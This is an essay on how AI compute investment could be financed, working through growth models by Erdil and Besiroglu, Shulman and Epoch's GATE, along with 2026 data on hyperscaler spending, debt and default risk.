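Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, avoid the problem of a falling price by expanding everything that AI workers need. Their model produces a single output from labor *L*, which can be human or AI, and machines and other capital *K*:

Y = T·L^0.7·K^0.3

where *T* is technology, held constant. The economy saves a share *s* of all output, not only of AI revenue. A fraction *f* of the savings buys AI workers at a cost of *c̄* each, and the rest buys machines:

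dL/dt = s·f·Y/c̄ − δL

dK/dt = s·(1−f)·Y − δK

Growth is fastest when *f* is 0.7. The economy then settles on a fixed ratio of machines to workers. With constant returns to scale, each new worker adds as much to output as earlier ones did, because each comes with new machines.

The price of work does fall on the way to that ratio. In the paper's figures for the United States in 2019, each worker has about $390,000 of capital, and a year of work is worth about $78,000. In the long run, with AI workers at $15,000 each, the model has only about $6,400 of machines per worker, and a year of work is worth about $23,000. The price drops by 71 percent and then stops falling. From then on, AI workers and machines both earn 1.5 times their cost each year. With a savings rate of 20 percent and no wear, growth is 0.2 × 1.5, or 30 percent a year, which matches the reinvestment equation.

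The cost per AI worker sets the growth rate:

| Cost per AI worker | Growth per year, with s = 0.2 and no wear |
|---|---|
| $1,500 | 151% |
| $15,000 | 30% |
| $37,500 | 16% |
| $150,000 | 6% |

A tenfold fall in *c̄* multiplies growth by five. The effect is smaller than tenfold because machines don't get cheaper along with the workers.

Erdil and Besiroglu get $15,000 by dividing an estimate of the human brain's computation, 10¹⁵ calculations a second, by the computation a dollar buys. The last row uses a higher estimate, 10¹⁶, and they concede that at this level explosive growth, which they define as 30 percent a year, looks unlikely at current prices. The $15,000 figure also seems to leave out energy. In their footnote, an H100 costs $30,000, plus $30,000 for energy over three years, and does 1.6 times as much computation as a brain. That comes to about $19,000 per worker for the chip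 alone and $37,500 with energy.

The paper mentions industrial robots at about $100,000 each but leaves them out of the average cost, *c̄*. If one AI worker in ten needed such a robot, *c̄* would rise from $15,000 to $25,000 and growth would fall to 21 percent.

Because the main estimate only just reaches 30 percent growth, smaller corrections matter too. With wear at 30 percent a year, the savings rate has to double to 40 percent, which the paper notes some East Asian countries have reached. Erdil and Besiroglu also find that delays of a few years between saving and finished capital could cut growth to roughly 60 percent of its original rate. They consider this small compared with the other uncertainties, but it would lower 30 percent growth to about 19. Cheaper hardware would raise growth. They cite a price of computation that halves about every two and a half years, so *c̄* could fall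 tenfold in eight years.

They acknowledge that their calculation ignores how demand could affect the price of computation. If everyone wants AI workers at once, chips will cost more, and *c̄* will rise just when it has to be low for the model's result to hold.

### Shulman's 300 hours

Shulman argues that reinvestment could be much faster. He estimates that an H100 does about as much computation as a human brain. The chip costs $30,000, which a skilled worker paid $100 an hour earns in 300 hours. If software let the chip do that person's work around the clock, the chip would pay for itself in less than two weeks. In the reinvestment equation, r/q would be 29 a year, and the number of chips could double every nine days if firms reinvested all their revenue and the price of chips stayed the same.

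He recognizes that chip prices would rise. The cost of a chip factory is normally spread over years of operation, but a buyer in a hurry would have to cover it much sooner. TSMC, which makes most of the leading chips, had revenue of about $70 billion in 2022 and plants and equipment worth about $100 billion. If it had to recover that $100 billion in one year on top of its usual revenue, it would have to charge about 2.4 times as much. Even if the whole price of an H100 rose by that factor, to $73,000, the chip would earn it back in a month.

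That leaves room for expensive chips, but it assumes the $100 wage. An H100 earned $3.10 an hour in late 2026, largely because no software yet lets one chip do all the work of a skilled professional. Once such software exists, the wage may keep the hourly price high at first. But if that price drops below $3.42, a $30,000 chip takes more than a year to pay for itself, even ignoring all other costs.

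Shulman expects a much larger drop. In the same interview, he says that an hour of a lawyer's or doctor's time could become tens of thousands of times cheaper relative to a piece of toast. At a cent an hour, a chip would take more than 300 years to earn $30,000. So the 300-hour figure is a good reason to expect a rush to build chips when human-level software arrives, but we can't use it to estimate how long the rush would last.

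Shulman's case for the longer run is closer to von Neumann's model. Chips, robots, factories and power plants would all expand together, so the limit would be how quickly the whole system can copy itself. He thinks robots could pay for themselves in well under a year. He cites studies that find the best solar panels in sunny places return the energy used to make them in about eight months, although this would take longer if manufacturers had to build new factories quickly. If AI and robots do all the work of making chips, a chip's price can fall along with the price of its work, so building more chips could still be worthwhile when that work sells for a cent an hour.

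## Who pays for new compute when AI firms keep little of the gain

AI firms can pay for new compute out of their own sales, by borrowing, or by selling shares. Borrowing and share sales draw on the savings of the whole economy, so compute can keep growing while AI revenue falls, but only if somebody with money has a reason to pay for it.

| Source of money | What limits it |
|---|---|
| AI firms' own revenue | What compute earns today, after other costs |
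| Outside capital | What investors expect a new unit to earn over its life, compared with its price and with other investments |
| Savings of the whole economy | Real output, and the share of it that people don't consume |

The last two overlap, because outside capital is part of the economy's savings. Real output limits how much capital investors can supply, and expected revenue limits how much of it they want to put into AI.

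### Plenty of money and little reason to spend it

In the earlier economy where cognitive work is hard to substitute for other inputs (σ = 0.5), multiplying cognitive work by ten raises yearly output from 1 to 1.82. Income from cognitive work falls from 0.5 to 0.165, while income from all other inputs rises from 0.5 to 1.65. If everyone saves a fifth of their income, total savings rise from 0.2 to 0.36, which is more than twice the revenue from cognitive work, so this economy can afford far more compute than AI firms could buy on their own.

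Investors will buy new compute only if it earns enough to cover wear and the return they want. Suppose a unit of compute does one unit of work a year, a fifth of all compute wears out each year, and investors want a 5 percent return. A unit must then earn 25 percent of its price every year. At the start it earns 0.5, so investors will pay up to 2 for it. After the tenfold increase it earns 0.0165, so they will pay at most 0.066. If a unit costs 1 to build, that cost has to fall by 93 percent before investors will buy another.

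Savers also have a better investment than compute, because one more unit of the other inputs adds 1.65 to output, a hundred times as much as one more unit of cognitive work. If firms can build those inputs, as they can robots and power plants, savers will fund them first, and the added inputs will later revive demand for compute. Doubling the other inputs raises output to 3.33 and the price of cognitive work from 0.0165 to 0.056. If the scarce input is land, savers can only bid up its price, and compute remains a bad investment.

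### Low value capture holds back research more than chips

In this economy, sellers of the nine extra units of cognitive work receive only 18 percent of the output those units add. But in a competitive market, the next chip's revenue equals the output it adds. A buyer who cared about the whole economy would therefore value its work at 0.0165, the same value a firm would, so the low share doesn't cause firms to buy too few chips.

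Research is different because a company has to pay for a whole discovery at once. Suppose developing a better AI model costs 0.4 a year and makes the nine extra units possible. The economy would gain 0.82, but a newcomer who sold the nine units would receive only 0.15. A company that already sold all the cognitive work would gain nothing, because the extra work would lower its total revenue. No seller would pay for the research, even though it is worthwhile. Customers would benefit most, but each would rather let the others pay.

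There is some evidence that AI firms capture little of the value in practice. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites online experiments in which Brynjolfsson and colleagues offered people choices to find out how much money they would want in return for giving up AI chatbots. The researchers estimate that the benefit to consumers is substantially larger than AI firms' revenue.

### When it pays to spend ahead of revenue

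Expected future uses can justify buying a chip that would lose money on today's uses. Suppose a chip costs $30,000, lasts five years and earns $5,000 a year after running costs, so its buyer loses $5,000. If a breakthrough after two years raises its earnings to $25,000 a year, the buyer makes $55,000. Ignoring interest, the purchase breaks even if the chance of the breakthrough is one in twelve.

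But a buyer who can get the same chip at the same price after the breakthrough should wait. Buying early makes sense if chips will be scarce by then, or if the compute helps bring about the breakthrough.

Rivalry is another reason to spend early. Ben Golub, an economist who reviewed the GATE model for Epoch AI, points out that firms in winner-take-all markets may overinvest to strengthen their claim on future monopoly profits. For example, if the winner will earn $100 billion and two companies have equal chances, each may be willing to spend up to $50 billion. Together they could spend the full $100 billion and leave their investors as a group with no profit, even if one company would have made the same discovery alone.

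A government can take into account gains that sellers never receive. In the worked case, the owners of other inputs gain 1.15 a year, so a 35 percent tax on that gain would pay for the research that no company wants to fund. A government might also buy compute for military reasons, regardless of the market price of the work it does. However, Golub notes that AI research can cause harm, such as political instability or loss of control over weapons, and that developers don't bear that harm either, so the best amount of spending for society could be lower than what firms choose.

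### How GATE sets investment for the whole economy

Epoch AI's 2025 model, *GATE*, avoids the question of who captures the gain. An imaginary planner controls the world's resources and tries to give households the best consumption over time, with less weight on the distant future. At each moment the planner divides up output:

consumption + compute hardware + hardware research + software research + other capital ≤ output

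The planner's budget doesn't include AI revenue. The planner can put any output that households can go without into compute, although building faster raises the cost of each unit.

Under these rules, compute investment may exceed 10 percent of world output, about 50 times its level in early 2025, before AI produces much value. The planner knows that enough compute will eventually automate every task, so it gains by investing early. With the default settings, the planner immediately spends 20 percent of world output on AI, or nearly $20 trillion a year. In its summary of *GATE*, Epoch AI calls this unrealistic and links it to the assumption that AI can replace people at every task without robots or other equipment.

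Actual plans are much smaller. S&P Global Ratings expects six companies to spend more than $7 trillion on data centers and AI from 2025 through 2030, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Executive Says Hyperscalers May Carry More AI Debt Than Is Visible* (2026). That averages about $1.2 trillion a year, or a little over 1 percent of world output.

Two optional settings make GATE's planner behave more like real investors. One makes the planner underestimate the return on research, much as a firm ignores the benefits that go to its competitors. The other leaves the planner unsure whether automation will stall partway, which reduces or delays investment. Neither setting adds prices or interest rates, so a user can't check whether investors in compute would get their money back.

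Golub considers a planner a reasonable starting point. He notes that markets that worked well enough would lead to the same investment, apart from the effect of research spillovers. He objects that the paper doesn't test how taxes, subsidies and other distortions would change the results, and that it holds constant how strongly people and AI complement each other, which will probably change as AI improves.

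In the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, economists Benzell and Fradkin (2025) object that the model's planner receives all the gains from automation. They disagree about which way this biases the model. Benzell expects rival companies to duplicate one another's training, so he would divide the model's training figures by five to reflect five leading developers, though he adds that this might delay the results by only a year. Fradkin guesses that it matters more that companies capture little of the value they create, which would make real investment too low.

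Benzell's main objection is that savings in GATE depend on the preferences of one representative household. People who expect to be rich soon may save less, just when AI requires more money. Automation also shifts income from workers to owners of capital, who may have different saving habits. In the worked case, the owners of other inputs end up with 91 percent of all income. Total savings are 0.20 if these owners save 10 percent of their income and sellers of cognitive work save 20 percent of theirs, but 0.69 if the owners save 40 percent instead. Benzell would let users set the saving rate, partly because governments can change it by running deficits.

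Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks the model is too conservative. In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, he praises how it represents money from automation funding new chip factories, but says it effectively leaves out AI that is faster or better than people. Such AI could improve software and build factories much sooner.

### Does better AI pay for its own compute?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and co-authors, describes a feedback loop in which better AI leads to more output, more output leads to more compute, and more compute leads to better AI. Whether the loop is strong enough to accelerate by itself depends largely on whether "output" means GDP or one firm's revenue.

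The paper's estimates imply that doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. If algorithms, data and chip prices stay the same, the loop accelerates when a 4.5-point gain more than doubles the money available for compute.

If output means GDP, nothing close to that has happened. The paper cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise their firms' output by 0.8 percent over the next three years.

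The condition looks achievable for a single firm. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. By the same calculation, revenue would have to grow about 12-fold to match that gain, and Anthropic's grew 13.6-fold in the year to the first half of 2026. But some of that growth came from customers who switched from competitors and from having more chips to serve them, so it overstates the effect of better models alone. The threefold yearly growth that the paper reports as typical for AI companies would fall well short.

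The paper also suggests treating output as the budget a company can raise from customers and investors together. By that definition, a better model can fund more compute before it has earned anything, because it raises investors' expectations. The paper claims that these expectations fund more of the labs' spending than current revenue does, but this is a judgment in a table of missing data. The same table says researchers still need to measure how financing costs respond to better models.

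Expectations can't raise spending forever. One of the paper's arguments against acceleration is that investment in AI research could "run out of GDP" if productivity grows too slowly to support it. Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, puts the largest cloud companies' capital spending at $2 trillion over two years, an average of $1 trillion a year. If spending doubled annually from that level, it would reach a tenth of today's world output in just over three years and all of it in less than seven.

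### What the largest companies spent in 2026

Until this year, the largest technology companies could pay for data centers mostly with cash from their existing businesses. By the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet and Amazon no longer could (Amazon figures from Moltzen, 2026, *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge*).

| July to September 2026 | Alphabet | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | $42.3 billion | $42.4 billion |
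| Capital spending | $51.4 billion | $77.3 billion |
| Shortfall | $9.1 billion | $34.9 billion |
| Spending as a share of cash from operations | 121% | 182% |

(These totals include spending that has nothing to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.)

Moltzen also reports a $5.4 billion shortfall at Oracle. As recently as September, a London research firm had projected that capital spending would take nearly all of the largest cloud companies' operating cash flow in 2026 (Saxena, 2026, *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*).

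Alphabet has raised much more than it needed to cover its shortfall so far. It announced $84.8 billion of new equity in June, and in the third quarter it sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. It will need the money because it expects capital spending to rise from $200 billion in 2026 to $300 billion in 2027. To cover the 2027 spending, cash from operations would have to be 77 percent higher than at the third quarter's pace. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's commitments, some of which run past 2031, total $1.08 trillion. That total is about two years of its current revenue.

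The US Federal Reserve reported in November that companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October, about five times the total for 2023. Such debt made up about 31 percent of borrowing by nonfinancial companies with good credit ratings, up from less than 6 percent in 2023. 樊 (2026) adds in *美联储重磅报告* that the pace of investment could soon exceed that of the 1990s telecom boom.

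Seven technology companies had more than $800 billion of debt on their balance sheets by mid-2026, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). They had a further $3 trillion in obligations from leases, contracts and guarantees, which have grown faster than their debt, according to Lichtenberg's *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (2026).

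AI revenue is growing too, but from a much lower level. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about a third of Alphabet's capital spending in the third quarter alone. Google Cloud's quarterly revenue more than doubled in a year to $30.7 billion, but that figure includes ordinary cloud services as well as AI.

Alphabet spent about $132 billion in the first nine months of 2026. To recover that over five years with a 10 percent return, it needs about $35 billion a year after running costs. Google Cloud's revenue is now at least $61 billion a year higher than a year ago, which could cover the new hardware if running costs take no more than about 43 percent of the increase. This is only a rough test of whether the spending is paying off, because some of the hardware isn't working yet and some of it serves Alphabet's other businesses, but it suggests that negative cash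 flow alone is poor evidence of overspending. Luke Lango, an independent analyst whom Gerut quotes, similarly described Alphabet's situation as a "how do we pay for it" problem rather than a lack of demand.

### Signs that finance is running ahead of returns

A company can have negative cash flow simply because it has many good projects. The extra yearly income from each dollar of new hardware, after running costs, is a more useful figure. The income needed to justify the purchase depends on interest rates and how long the hardware stays useful.

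| Interest rate | Useful life | Yearly income needed per dollar of hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8% | 5 years | 22 cents |
| 8.65% | 5 years | 25 cents |
| 8.65% | 3 years | 39 cents |

Oracle pays 2.8 percent on notes it issued in 2020 and 8.65 percent on much longer-term notes it sold this fall. That increase adds only 3 cents to the yearly income needed, while shortening the chips' life from five years to three adds 14 cents. Falling rents for two- or three-year-old chips would therefore be a stronger warning than rising interest rates, especially if companies kept borrowing to buy more chips.

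Revenue that comes from the industry's own investments is another warning sign. Suppose a chip maker buys $10 billion of shares in an AI company, which spends the money on that maker's chips. The chip maker reports $10 billion of revenue, although no customer has yet paid for any AI work. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that such circular financing makes underlying demand hard to gauge, and that current valuations depend on very ambitious earnings expectations. To judge whether AI revenue covers the cost of compute, an analyst should count only money from final customers.

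Resale guarantees can hide losses for a while. 樊 describes how chip makers guarantee the resale value of chips used as loan collateral. If weak demand lowers resale prices, the chip maker has to make up the difference just as its own sales decline.

Lenders may lose confidence before revenue falls. Brill (2026), in *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, argues that credit may determine the pace of AI, though as a bond manager he has an interest in that view. The price of insurance against default shows how much lenders' confidence varies between companies. On November 30, insuring $10 million of debt from the neocloud CoreWeave cost about $2.3 million up front plus $500,000 a year for five years. If creditors recover 40 percent after a default, that price implies roughly a 65 percent chance of default within five years. The same calculation gives about 25 percent for Oracle and 10 percent for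 Nvidia. These figures overstate the odds because sellers charge extra for taking the risk. But the price for Oracle has risen sharply. In July 2024, a buyer of the same protection received about $260,000 up front, and a buyer now pays about $1 million.
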